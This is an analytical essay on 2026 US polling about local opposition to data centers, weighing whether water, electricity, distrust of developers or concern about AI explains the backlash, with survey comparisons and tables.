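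Masley's 14% to 27% of the 71% who were opposed is about 10% to 19% of American adults, while Hill's maximum would be about 29%. If everyone who mentioned AI dropped their opposition, 52% to 61% of adults would still be opposed on Masley's figures, but only 42% would be at Hill's maximum. In practice, many of the people who mentioned AI also mentioned water or bills and would probably stay opposed.

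These figures are approximate because they combine two samples. According to the full results from Gallup (2026), the 71% comes from telephone interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen adults in March. The reasons come from an April web survey of Gallup's standing panel, and *AI data centers Gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 2,054. The opponents in April may have differed from those in March, and people may type different reasons than they would give an interviewer. The March poll's margin of error of plus or minus four points matters less, because it would move Masley's upper figure of 19% by only about one point.

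### Polls that leave little room for AI

Fox News asked voters in July for their primary reason for opposing data centers. Balara (2026) reports in *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* that voters opposed building them in their area by a 40-point margin and cited energy use, water use and pollution. Masley takes the results as clear evidence that people are worried about the immediate effects of the buildings, but he also recognizes that the question could miss people who care about AI but have a different main concern. Carol, for example, would have given her well as her primary reason, so the poll would not have recorded her concern about her son's job.

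A survey by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) could not have detected concern about AI. For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) surveyed 2,187 people through YouGov in March. They asked everyone, including people who supported data centers, for their biggest environmental concern. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Losing work to AI isn't an environmental concern, so even someone who worried only about that would have had to choose something like electricity or water.

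Clark and colleagues suggest that electricity may have replaced water as the main worry in the months before their survey, but later polls don't support this. In Gallup's April poll, opponents of data centers cited water and energy equally often. When the University of Virginia asked opponents for their reasons in June, "water" was among the words they used most. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a presentation from August, reports that water use was the critical factor when people chose which sort of data center they would build. Whether water or electricity ranks higher probably depends more on the question asked than on the month. "Electricity" is also an ambiguous answer, because it may refer to the climate or to the monthly bill.

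People worry about nearly every possible harm when a pollster lists them and asks about each one. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the AI policy group ARI, reports a July Morning Consult survey of 2,202 registered voters. The survey asked about six possible effects of data center construction, and between 73% and 77% of voters were very or somewhat concerned about each one.

In the poll, 77% of voters were worried about higher electricity bills, and the same share were worried about deals made without public input and about taxpayer subsidies of unknown cost. Heavy water use worried 74%, and industrial noise 73%. The equal figures for bills and deals support the local-harms and distrust readings equally well. None of the six concerns in the poll was about AI, so we can't tell from it whether voters would have been just as worried about that.

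### When the list includes AI

In its June survey, the University of Virginia did include AI, asking people how much each of five factors had influenced their judgment: quality of life for local residents, local economic effects, AI development, environmental effects, and effects on local resources. The university reports that a wide majority considered "5 or more factors", which must mean all five, since the survey listed only five. Close to 80% of opponents considered all five, as did a similar share of supporters.

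About four in five opponents said AI development played at least some part in their decision, at least three times the share who brought up AI in Gallup's survey. Masley writes that Americans mostly decline to mention AI when they have the chance to add it to their other complaints. That is true when they have to think of it themselves, but most opponents in this survey agreed that AI was a factor when asked about it.

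The same survey had an open-ended question, and the opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". The contrast with the list therefore can't be due to Virginia's sample being unusual. A list reminds people of concerns they wouldn't have thought to write down. It also makes it easy to agree that something matters when it hardly does, which may be why ARI's six concerns all scored so high. Four in five is too high an estimate of how many people oppose data centers because of AI, and Gallup's 14% is probably too low.

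The 80% figure among supporters is another reason for caution. AI development presumably made many of them more favorable, so an answer that AI influenced someone's view doesn't show in which direction. Most opponents probably meant that AI counted against the data center, but some may have liked the idea of AI and cared more about the water.

When Axios reported the Milltown Partners poll, it called data centers a "stand-in" for anger about AI. That is Axios's interpretation; none of the poll results it reports measures how many people oppose data centers because of AI. Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and May 20, with extra respondents from Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, which all have data center projects under way.

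The poll also asked about other concerns, and the answers look much like everyone else's. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that about half of respondents were concerned about local environmental effects and a larger share cited household costs. Milltown researcher Tom Brookes attributed the results to a broader mood, saying AI is arriving when Americans "already feel angry, insecure and pessimistic".

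The AI labs that Milltown advises have a stake in why the public opposes their data centers. It is hard to say which answer they would prefer. If the cause is general pessimism, no particular company is to blame, but a lab could fix a water problem much more easily than it could change the national mood.

Public First's August presentation shows the clearest conflict between the reasons people give and what predicts their opinion. When the firm made people choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs, especially if they were inclined to oppose a data center. Yet people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers than those who didn't. They were also more pessimistic in general, which may explain some of their opposition, but the gap was far wider for data centers.

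This could be the influence of AI that a count of stated reasons misses. But people may also have got angry about a data center first and then decided that AI was bad for society too. A single survey can't show which opinion came first.

### Do people know their own reasons?

All these polls assume that people can report why they hold an opinion. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of psychology experiments, including several of their own. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

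Another of their experiments is closer to the data center case. Students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who spoke English with a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. The students who saw the cold version tended to find his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and they believed that these things had made them like him less. But his accent and face were the same in both films, and it was their dislike of him that had lowered their opinion of his accent.

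Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own judgments. They give whatever explanation seems plausible, and it is right when the plausible cause is also the real one. Water use is a very plausible reason to oppose a data center, so people might cite it whether or not it influenced them. If the opposition is really about AI, people who cite water are like the students who disliked a teacher because he was cold but blamed his accent.

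The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the conclusion went too far. Each participant saw only one version of an experiment, they argued, and so couldn't have known what the researchers had changed between groups. They said psychologists should ask when people can report their reasons, instead of whether they ever can, and that people probably do so more accurately on tasks that are new and interesting to them.

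In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected the result only by setting the order of comparison, and a shopper who said she had chosen on quality would have been giving a fair account of her thinking.

A resident who has spent six months fighting a rezoning can probably explain her motives more reliably than a poll respondent who first thought about data centers when the survey arrived. Most respondents are more like the second person. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers, although most expect them to harm the environment and local resources.

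Some opinions aren't consistent either. About 10% of people in the Caltech survey supported a ban on data centers at the national, state or county level and also supported building one in their own county. Clark and colleagues think these people didn't realize that the ban would stop a data center in their county. A few may have wanted a ban but also wanted the tax revenue if construction was going to happen anyway.

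People know they have opinions about AI, which also sets it apart from the position of a pair of stockings. The shoppers denied that position had influenced them when the researchers asked directly, whereas most of Virginia's respondents agreed that AI had influenced them. For many people, AI may be an ordinary secondary reason that they leave out of a short answer rather than an unconscious influence.

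### Checking the reasons against other answers

If people oppose data centers for the reasons they give, those who worry most about a problem should be the most opposed. In Gallup's March poll, this held for the environment. Jones reports that 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The pattern was much weaker for energy. Among people who worried about its availability and affordability, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who didn't.

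The environmental reasons pass this test fairly well, though party probably accounts for part of the gap, since Democrats worry more about the environment and also oppose data centers more strongly. The energy result counts against the view that the opposition is mainly about electricity bills. Even among people who weren't worried about the environment, about half were opposed. Their reasons may have been noise, traffic or AI.

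Gallup's full results by party suggest that environmental worry explains less of the opposition among Republicans than among Democrats. Among Democrats, 56% worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, and the same share strongly opposed having one nearby. Among Republicans, only 27% worried a great deal, but 39% were strongly opposed. So at least 12% of Republicans, or nearly a third of the party's strong opponents, were strongly opposed without worrying a great deal, though some of them worried a fair amount. These numbers are rough because the sample contained only a few hundred Republicans.

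The design of the March poll may also have led people to link the two subjects. It was part of Gallup's annual survey on the environment, and interviewers asked about the environmental impact of AI data centers well before they asked whether people would want one nearby. Someone who had already said she worried a great deal about that impact might have found it odd to say she favored having one nearby.

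A Pew survey of 10,548 adults that ended in August gives some support to the idea that a general dislike can spread to particular beliefs, as it did with the teacher's accent. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%. The share with a negative view of their effect on local jobs and local tax revenue rose by nine points, even though the case for data centers is strongest on those two issues.

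If people had been learning only about water and power from the news, they would have had less reason to become more negative about tax revenue. The pattern makes more sense if many people had formed a bad overall impression of data centers and applied it to whatever Pew asked about. But stories about tax breaks were also circulating, so people may have learned about each problem separately. Even if a bad overall impression did shape their answers, the Pew figures don't show whether it began with AI, big tech or an alarming story about a resident's well.

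People may also choose their reasons to suit the audience. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study that found 90% of public comments at local government meetings were negative, with water and power as the main concerns. A resident who wants to win has good reason to talk about water there, because county officials can act on a water problem but can't do much about AI. But people give similar reasons to pollsters, who don't decide permits, so tactics can't explain most of the focus on water and power.

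Masley would still take voters at their word, although he grants that people's beliefs are "often opaque even to themselves". A commenter on his post makes the same point about other issues, arguing that complaints about immigration are mostly about immigration rather than economic anxiety.

This seems right as a rule for dealing with voters. A county official who hears 50 people talk about their wells should find out about the wells. But fairness to voters isn't evidence about what caused their opinions, and predicting whether a recycled-water system would end the opposition requires knowing the causes. Masley's rule does sensibly put the burden of proof on anyone who says the real reason is something else. They should have evidence beyond the fact that people can be wrong about themselves. Public First's correlation is evidence of that kind, though not strong evidence. So are the University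 of Virginia's later experiments, and Cole (2026) writes in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that they point to anxiety about AI and distrust of institutions.

Masley's concession also means that the reasons people give could change even if the causes of their opposition did not. He thinks politicians could persuade people that the fight was "always about" something else. If a popular candidate spent the next year telling voters that data centers will let AI take their jobs, many more of them might mention AI the next time Gallup asked, including some who had turned against data centers because of the water.

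## Are data centers judged differently from other large facilities?

Comparing data centers with other buildings avoids the problem that people may not know their own reasons for objecting. If people object to a data center only because it is big and noisy and uses a lot of power and water, they should object about as much to any other facility with the same drawbacks. If they object much more to the data center, something else must explain the difference, perhaps AI or distrust of the developer.

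No other facility matches a data center exactly, though, and people react to the harms they expect, which may not be the real ones. Someone who is sure a data center will empty her well would prefer almost anything else, even a factory that uses more water. So even if data centers face much more opposition than similar facilities, local harms could still explain it, as long as people exaggerate those harms. Benefits also complicate the comparison, because a town might welcome a smelly plant that employs 800 people and reject a clean one that employs 40.

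The comparisons also need to come from a single poll, because two polls from the same week of August 2026 found very different levels of opposition to a local data center. Heatmap's *75% of Americans Now Oppose Local Data Center Development* (2026) gives the higher figure, while ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports 46%. ITIF is a technology think tank that wants the country to build more data centers. Its poll covered all adults, whereas Heatmap's covered 2,045 registered voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*. The bigger difference is probably that 28% of ITIF's respondents took neither side, compared with about 10% of Heatmap's.

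### Nuclear power plants

In Gallup's March poll, 71% opposed a local data center and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. According to Fortune (2026), opposition to a nuclear plant has not risen above 63% in Gallup's polls since 2001, so data centers were more unpopular than nuclear plants had been in any of those polls. Heatmap's August poll found a wider gap, with 44% supporting a nuclear plant nearby and 15% supporting a data center, according to *Shocking statistic* (Mark, 2026).

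This ranking looks odd if people are judging only what the facilities do to their surroundings. Fortune describes both nuclear plants and data centers as heavy users of water. Nuclear plants also release heated water that can disrupt life in rivers and lakes, they produce radioactive waste, and people have feared accidents at them for decades. But a nuclear plant adds electricity to the grid while a data center uses it, which could matter a lot to someone worried about bills. This difference can't fully explain the ranking, because 65% of the people in Gallup's poll who weren't worried about energy still opposed a data center.

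Nuclear power is also a poor measure of ordinary opposition. Emmet Penney, a historian of the industry at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, told Heatmap that nuclear plants and data centers both stoke a "fear of bigness". He thinks data centers represent a loss of control over everyday life because AI means change, and that nuclear power represented the same loss when dishwashers and washing machines were changing American homes. He says opponents fixed on radioactive waste from nuclear plants and water use by data centers, which he considers minor problems compared with the benefits. If Penney is right, people resist both partly because of what they represent, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much symbolism adds to the unpopularity of data centers.

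The Spokesman-Review reports a poll suggesting that voters in Virginia, which has a large cluster of data centers outside Washington, now find them almost as undesirable as nuclear plants. But the comparison is loose because the nuclear figure comes from a 2023 national poll, in which 33% of respondents were comfortable with a plant in their community.

Fracking is another possible comparison. Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) points out that data centers are about as unpopular in cities as in the countryside, with opposition exceeding support by 63 points in rural areas and slightly less in urban ones. Most new data centers will be in rural areas, so we might expect a larger difference if people were reacting to projects they expected to live beside. But most existing ones are in urban areas, and the survey question asks everyone to imagine one near home,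 however unlikely that is.

### An ordinary industrial project

In late 2025, data centers didn't stand out nearly as much. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes the YouGov survey from that November in which slightly more people supported a local data center than opposed one. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four projects in their area. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 as neutral.

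E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. Axios reports that 52% opposed a petrochemical plant and 23% supported one. The position of data centers roughly fits the local-harms reading, since they pollute less than petrochemical plants and employ fewer people than car factories. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers as they do other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens.

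Two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That relationship shrank by about half once he accounted for the other beliefs. Whether people thought the data center would improve or harm the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as the next most important belief.

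The last result may be partly circular. Asking whether a project would make your town a worse place to live is close to asking whether you want it. Someone who disliked a data center because of AI might well say it would harm quality of life, and the analysis would then attribute that dislike to quality of life, because AI wasn't among the five effects the survey covered.

Tom's Hardware reports an Ipsos survey from around the same time in which 47% opposed an AI data center near their community, more than opposed apartment buildings or mixed-use developments. This comparison is weak because an apartment building has few of a data center's drawbacks. Ansolabehere's four projects are better matched, but he surveyed people before most of the fall in support. His conclusion that data centers are "not uniquely controversial" no longer fits the polls from the following summer.

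### Last of ten

In August 2026, Public First surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF about ten things that someone might build in their community. Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed.

| Development | Net support | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | +43 | 58% | 15% |
| Road or highway | +30 | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farm | +25 | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | +21 | 44% | 23% |
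| Wind farm | +21 | 43% | 22% |
| Train station | +18 | 43% | 25% |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 42% | 26% |
| Office complex | +10 | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or other electric infrastructure | +2 | 35% | 33% |
| Data center | −20 | 26% | 46% |

Data centers came last, 22 points behind power plants and 41 points behind warehouses. Everything else on the list had more supporters than opponents, so a general dislike of construction can't explain the result. But people may support new housing in general and still oppose an apartment block on their own street.

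Solar farms share several features that supposedly make data centers unpopular. They cover a lot of rural land, employ hardly anyone once built and often send their product elsewhere. Garimella calls data centers the first big industrial buildout that doesn't provide jobs, but solar and wind farms came earlier and have about twice as many supporters as opponents here, so a lack of jobs evidently isn't enough to make a facility unpopular. Solar farms are also quiet, use little water and add power to the grid, so their popularity fits the local-harms reading well.

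Local politics doesn't always follow the national ranking. Heatmap reports that officials in Pinal County, Arizona, unanimously rejected an 8,122-acre solar farm months after approving several data centers.

Public First also asked people to imagine nearby land that had no other viable use. Given a choice, 49% would leave it empty and 33% would put a data center on it. Some of Gallup's respondents had complained that there were better uses for the land, but that objection doesn't apply here. Among people planning to vote Republican, 44% would leave the land empty, compared with 56% of those planning to vote Democratic.

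### Traditional data centers and AI data centers

None of these comparisons separates opposition to AI from opposition to data centers in general, which would require comparing two data centers that differ only in what they do. In Heatmap's August poll, the AI data center was less popular than the traditional one. But Masley points out that the traditional one was also much less popular than other kinds of buildings, so part of the opposition seems to exist without AI.

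Public First asked whether America should build more data centers for particular purposes. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% were opposed, a net support of +18. (ITIF calls the 42% a majority, but it is a plurality.) For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% were opposed, a net support of −2. Changing the purpose to AI training therefore lowered net support by 20 points.

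| Group | Net support, banking and streaming | Net support, training AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | 20 points |
| Plan to vote Democratic | +14 | −12 | 26 points |
| Plan to vote Republican | +35 | +22 | 13 points |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | 23 points |

Some of the 20 points probably come from people who object to the size of AI data centers. A large AI data center can use at least four times as much electricity as a traditional one, so someone with no opinion of AI could still prefer a data center that stores photos.

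The 20-point difference also reflects how useful people find each service. Nearly everyone uses online banking or streams video, but many people never knowingly use the results of AI training. Public First's question about data centers for government records helps a little to separate usefulness from AI, because few people think of government records as a service they use. Net support for those data centers was +11, which is 13 points above AI training. The remaining 7 points, about a third of the difference, may therefore come from people finding banking and streaming useful. But some people distrust the government with their data, as they did in the fight over the National Data Center, so this comparison could understate the effect of AI.

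The question about office space avoids the problem of size, because an office full of AI researchers uses about as much water and power as an office full of accountants. Net support was +5 for offices where an American tech company would set up an AI laboratory, compared with +10 for an office complex in the respondent's own community. People usually accept a project more readily somewhere in the country than near home, so ordinary offices would probably have scored above +10 if Public First had asked about them nationally. The real gap between AI offices and ordinary ones is therefore probably more than five points, though some of it may be a reaction to the words "tech company" in the question rather than to AI.

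This is better evidence that AI itself reduces support for a building than the lists of stated reasons are. But more people still favored the AI offices than opposed them, so the large majorities against data centers seem to depend on the physical drawbacks too, or at least on people believing in them.

A rough estimate of AI's share of the opposition can be made by assuming that people who heard "a new data center" in the local question pictured one for AI, and that changing its purpose to banking would raise net support by 20 points locally, as it did nationally. Net support for a local data center would then rise from −20 to 0, close to the +2 for a power plant. On these assumptions, the link with AI accounts for nearly all of the 22-point gap between data centers and power plants, but only about half of the 41-point gap between data centers and warehouses. Both shares would be smaller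 if some of the 20-point difference is about size rather than AI.

The 20 points are compatible with the much smaller effect Change Research found when it left AI out of its question, because Change Research's respondents could still assume the data center was for AI. Public First told people it was for something else.

Seb Wride, the head of research at Public First, says opposition is growing "not just because of concerns about water and energy use" and that it reflects concern about AI in general. The poll supports his view that the opposition isn't only about water and energy. It shows that AI is part of the explanation, but not that it is the larger part. One poll also can't show whether concern about AI caused the opposition to grow.

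### Well-liked companies and well-liked warehouses

Masley argues that distrust of technology companies doesn't explain the opposition, partly because the companies are well liked. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Amazon rivals the military as one of the country's most popular institutions. Strong disapproval is highest for Meta, at 22%, but even its Facebook has 13 points more approval than disapproval. In Heatmap's August poll, opposition to data centers exceeded support by 60 points.

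Hatred of particular companies can explain only part of this opposition. In that poll, more than six in ten voters strongly opposed a data center near them. At most 42% strongly disapproved of any of the four companies, and the true share must be lower because many people must strongly disapprove of more than one. A large share of the strong opponents therefore have no strong objection to any of the companies most likely to build the data center.

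Masley also cites the popularity of Amazon warehouses. The Harvard and ITIF polls found similar support for warehouses without naming Amazon, so naming the company doesn't seem to lower support much.

Masley rejects the argument that people benefit more from warehouses because warehouses bring Amazon's services closest to home. But people who expect every big company to take more than it gives might make an exception when they can see how they will benefit.

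People may also distrust data center projects more than they distrust the tech companies behind them. Many developers are little-known firms that build a data center and rent it to a hyperscaler such as Google, so a resident who likes Google may still distrust a project if an unfamiliar company bought the land. Few pollsters ask about the developer separately from the better-known company.

### Power lines and coal plants

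Some commentators use high-voltage transmission lines to test whether people oppose data centers because of real harms. The lines use no water, burn nothing and make little noise, so people who object only to real harms should hardly mind them. Yet in Heatmap's comparison, transmission lines were nearly as unpopular as coal plants, which pollute the local air. The commentators conclude that people dislike building anything that seems to serve big technology, and then find reasons to object.

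The high opposition to power lines is hard to reconcile with the view that the public weighs harms accurately. But power lines do harm the people who live under them. They spoil views, may lower house prices and sometimes cross land whose owner never agreed to it, while most of the electricity goes elsewhere. In this way they resemble data centers more than the argument implies, and a resident could object to both for the same local reasons.

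Transmission lines also make a poor control group in 2026 because many of them serve data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, cited by NationofChange, counted 130 transmission projects that regulators in seven states approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers. People who oppose data centers have an obvious reason to oppose the lines that supply them, so some of the hostility to transmission lines may result from the dispute over data centers.

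Coal plants fit the local-harms reading less well, because they damage their neighbors' health more than most data centers do but were still more popular in Heatmap's poll. People may not know how harmful coal is, or may think more about the jobs and electricity. Caulfield's point about party loyalty also applies, since many Republicans know that their side favors coal. That gives coal plants dependable supporters that data centers have never had. Coal's lead could come largely from those supporters, even if everyone else judged both facilities by their effects.

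### The University of Virginia experiment

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed a politically representative sample of 809 American adults. It randomly assigned each person a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and asked how they would feel about having it within 10 miles of home. Because each person judged only one facility, nobody could rate the data center lower for seeming worse than a warehouse they had just considered.

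Cole says the researchers chose the other three facilities to compare with data centers, hoping to isolate the features that drive opposition. Warehouses are linked to big tech through Amazon, but use fewer resources and bring more permanent jobs. Nuclear plants have obvious hazards but no link to big business, and landfills take up space but are clearly necessary.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred nuclear plants to data centers. Landfills have nothing to do with AI or Amazon, so local drawbacks alone can be enough to make a facility the least popular.

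If the groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people. With groups that small, a gap of less than roughly 10 percentage points between two facilities could plausibly be due to chance. The preference for nuclear plants over data centers is easier to believe because Gallup and Heatmap also found it in larger samples.

The researchers then asked how much each facility would benefit the respondents themselves, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Expected benefits to the town explained much of people's willingness to accept a facility. Data centers came last on local benefits, but people thought they would help the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits rose steadily from the respondents themselves up to the country.

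People also wrote down the thoughts they had while judging their facility. One in three of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. For data centers the share was 15%, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical, probably from only about six people. The difference in shares is too large to be due to chance. It also strengthens the reply to Masley, because his answer was about the companies' services, while the benefit people had in mind was employment, and a resident can want jobs at an Amazon warehouse without wanting to use Amazon more.

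Respondents also rated whether the company behind the project would break promises, alter facts to get what it wanted or hurt the community to get ahead. They considered data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least. These ratings are some of the most direct evidence for the distrust reading, since they measure what people expect a developer to do rather than whether they like Google. Cole attributes the low opinion of developers to the lack of local benefits. People may also expect few benefits because they don't believe the developer.

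The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants by their pros and cons, but that with data centers "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, Kutner (2026) quotes Maura Austin, one of the researchers, as saying that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers".

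The experiment shows that the kind of facility caused the differences in people's answers, because random assignment should have made the groups otherwise alike. It doesn't show that AI was the reason. A data center also differs from a warehouse in its power use, water use and number of employees, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. To isolate AI, the researchers would have needed another group to judge a data center of the same size that stored something like bank records.

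The questions about benefits and opportunism can't establish why people oppose data centers, because the researchers measured those beliefs but didn't experimentally vary them. Someone who already disliked data centers for any reason could have rated them poorly on both. Even if the answers do reflect the causes of people's opposition, the main cause appears to be their beliefs about jobs and other benefits for the town. Cole describes the pattern as a key driver of NIMBYism, in which people refuse to bear local burdens for benefits that go elsewhere.

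Respondents also rated data centers nearly as beneficial to the country as nuclear plants, which would be unlikely if they had simply condemned the AI industry. They may think AI is good for the economy and still fear it, or they may accept that America needs data centers but want them built in another town.

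## Did opinion of AI change when opinion of data centers did?

If growing dislike of AI turned people against data centers, opinion of both should have worsened over the same period. Masley argues that this didn't happen, because opinion of AI has barely changed in years. Polls that repeat the same questions can test his claim, and they also show which groups turned against data centers.

### How quickly opinion turned

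Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked registered voters the same question four times in a year. It told them that data centers power the internet, apps and AI, and asked whether they would support or oppose one near their home. In August 2025, 43% were in favor and 42% were opposed, according to Gizmodo. By February 2026, 28% were in favor and 52% were opposed. Opposition reached 71% in May and 75% in August. NationofChange reports that strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year.

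Opposition rose by about 10 points in the six months to February, by about 19 in the next three months, and by only 4 in the three after that. The rise may have slowed because few people were left to persuade.

The decline probably began before Heatmap's first poll. In March 2025, Change Research found that 51% of voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26% opposed it. By December, 52% opposed it.

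Many people had no firm opinion at first. Navigator Research polled Americans when most were hearing little about data centers, and found 36% in favor of a local one, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported that most people were still barely paying attention in December 2025. So part of the rise in opposition came from people forming a first opinion, though the fall in support shows that others changed their minds.

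Beliefs about electricity bills changed at about the same pace as local opposition. Heatmap's Robinson Meyer (2026) reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* that the share of Americans who blamed data centers for higher power prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026, an increase of 25 points, compared with 29 for local opposition. The local-harms reading predicts this pattern, but the polls can't show which change came first. People who already oppose data centers may be quicker to blame them for higher bills.

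### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about both data centers and AI in two surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. The share who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

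Demand for regulation hardly changed either. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a difference that could also be due to chance. Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst at the center, contrasted these steady answers with the "dramatic move" on data centers.

Most of the respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the result. The full tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compare the answers of the 1,241 people interviewed twice. Among them, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, and the expectation of harm from AI fell by 1.4. Allowing for sampling error, the true change in that expectation was probably between a fall of 5.1 points and a rise of 2.3.

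Even if pessimism about AI really rose by 2.3 points, and every new pessimist also turned against data centers, that would account for less than a fifth of the new opposition. On this measure at least, growing pessimism about AI doesn't explain why people turned against data centers in those months.

Changing views of AI could raise opposition to data centers even if the average view of AI stayed the same. This would happen if people who grew more worried about AI turned against data centers, while those who grew less worried didn't become more supportive of them. Individual answers about AI did change a fair amount between the surveys, but nothing in the published results suggests this pattern.

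### Other measures of opinion about AI

Annenberg asked a broad question, and not all other surveys found opinion as steady. A yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years. Young adults in particular became more skeptical about its overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. But Gallup describes these shifts as modest, while opinion of data centers moved by dozens of points.

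By contrast, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported in June that the share of voters who described AI as frightening or dangerous had fallen from 16% in 2023 to 10%. Only 1% mentioned preventing data centers when describing their feelings about AI.

Concern about AI did grow on one subject, its effects on the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which found that Americans were more worried about these effects than a year earlier. Most of these effects come from data centers, so a person alarmed by reading about a data center's water use would give a more negative answer to a question about AI and the environment, even if nothing else about AI bothered her. Her opinion of data centers would then have changed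 her opinion of AI.

Seb Wride of Public First attributes the opposition partly to "growing concern about AI in general". The Annenberg surveys found no such growth between the spring and the summer. Both can be true if concern grew before the spring, and Public First describes negative sentiment about AI as growing from one year to the next. In that case, a change in opinion of AI could explain only the earlier part of the fall in support for data centers.

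### How a steady dislike could still matter

According to the salience argument, people like Carol, who already disliked AI, could turn against data centers once AI was more on their minds, without disliking it more. This could account for the entire rise in opposition. Suppose, using made-up numbers close to Annenberg's, that 40% of adults expected harm from AI in both surveys. In the spring, 60% of them opposed a local data center, and by the summer, after hearing more about what the buildings are for, 90% did. National opposition would rise by 12 points, even though nobody's view of AI had changed and the other 60% of adults had not changed their minds about data centers.

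If something like this happened, opposition should have grown most among the groups most worried about AI. Annenberg's tables allow a rough check.

| Group | Expected harm from AI, spring | Opposed a local data center, spring | Opposed, summer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% | 49% | 61% | 12 points |
| Under 30 | 53% | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| 30 to 49 | 47% | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
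| 50 to 64 | 36% | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| 65 and over | 32% | 41% | 57% | 16 points |
| Democrats | 45% | 57% | 69% | 12 points |
| Independents | 42% | 51% | 53% | 2 points |
| Republicans | 38% | 39% | 54% | 15 points |

Opposition to data centers rose most among Republicans and people over 65, the groups least worried about AI in the spring. This is only weak evidence against the idea that an existing dislike of AI caused most of the rise. Opposition had less room to grow among young people because most of them were already opposed. Among young people who weren't already opposed, a net total of about 29% became opponents, compared with 27% among people over 65. The samples are also small, especially for independents, so a difference of a few points between the groups' increases means little.

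Between the March and July surveys, the share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who had heard a great deal fell from 27% to 23%. These figures give no sign that AI was more on people's minds in July, though they don't measure that directly.

Data centers, by contrast, became much more familiar. Change Research says that in early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities, and that by mid-2025 about two-thirds had heard at least something about data centers. By January 2026, a broad majority knew of them, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026).

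People who had heard more about data centers tended to view them more negatively. In the same January survey, reported in the Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought the centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. That fits Masley's view that news coverage turned people against data centers. It also fits the salience argument, since people who learned about data centers also learned that AI companies wanted them.

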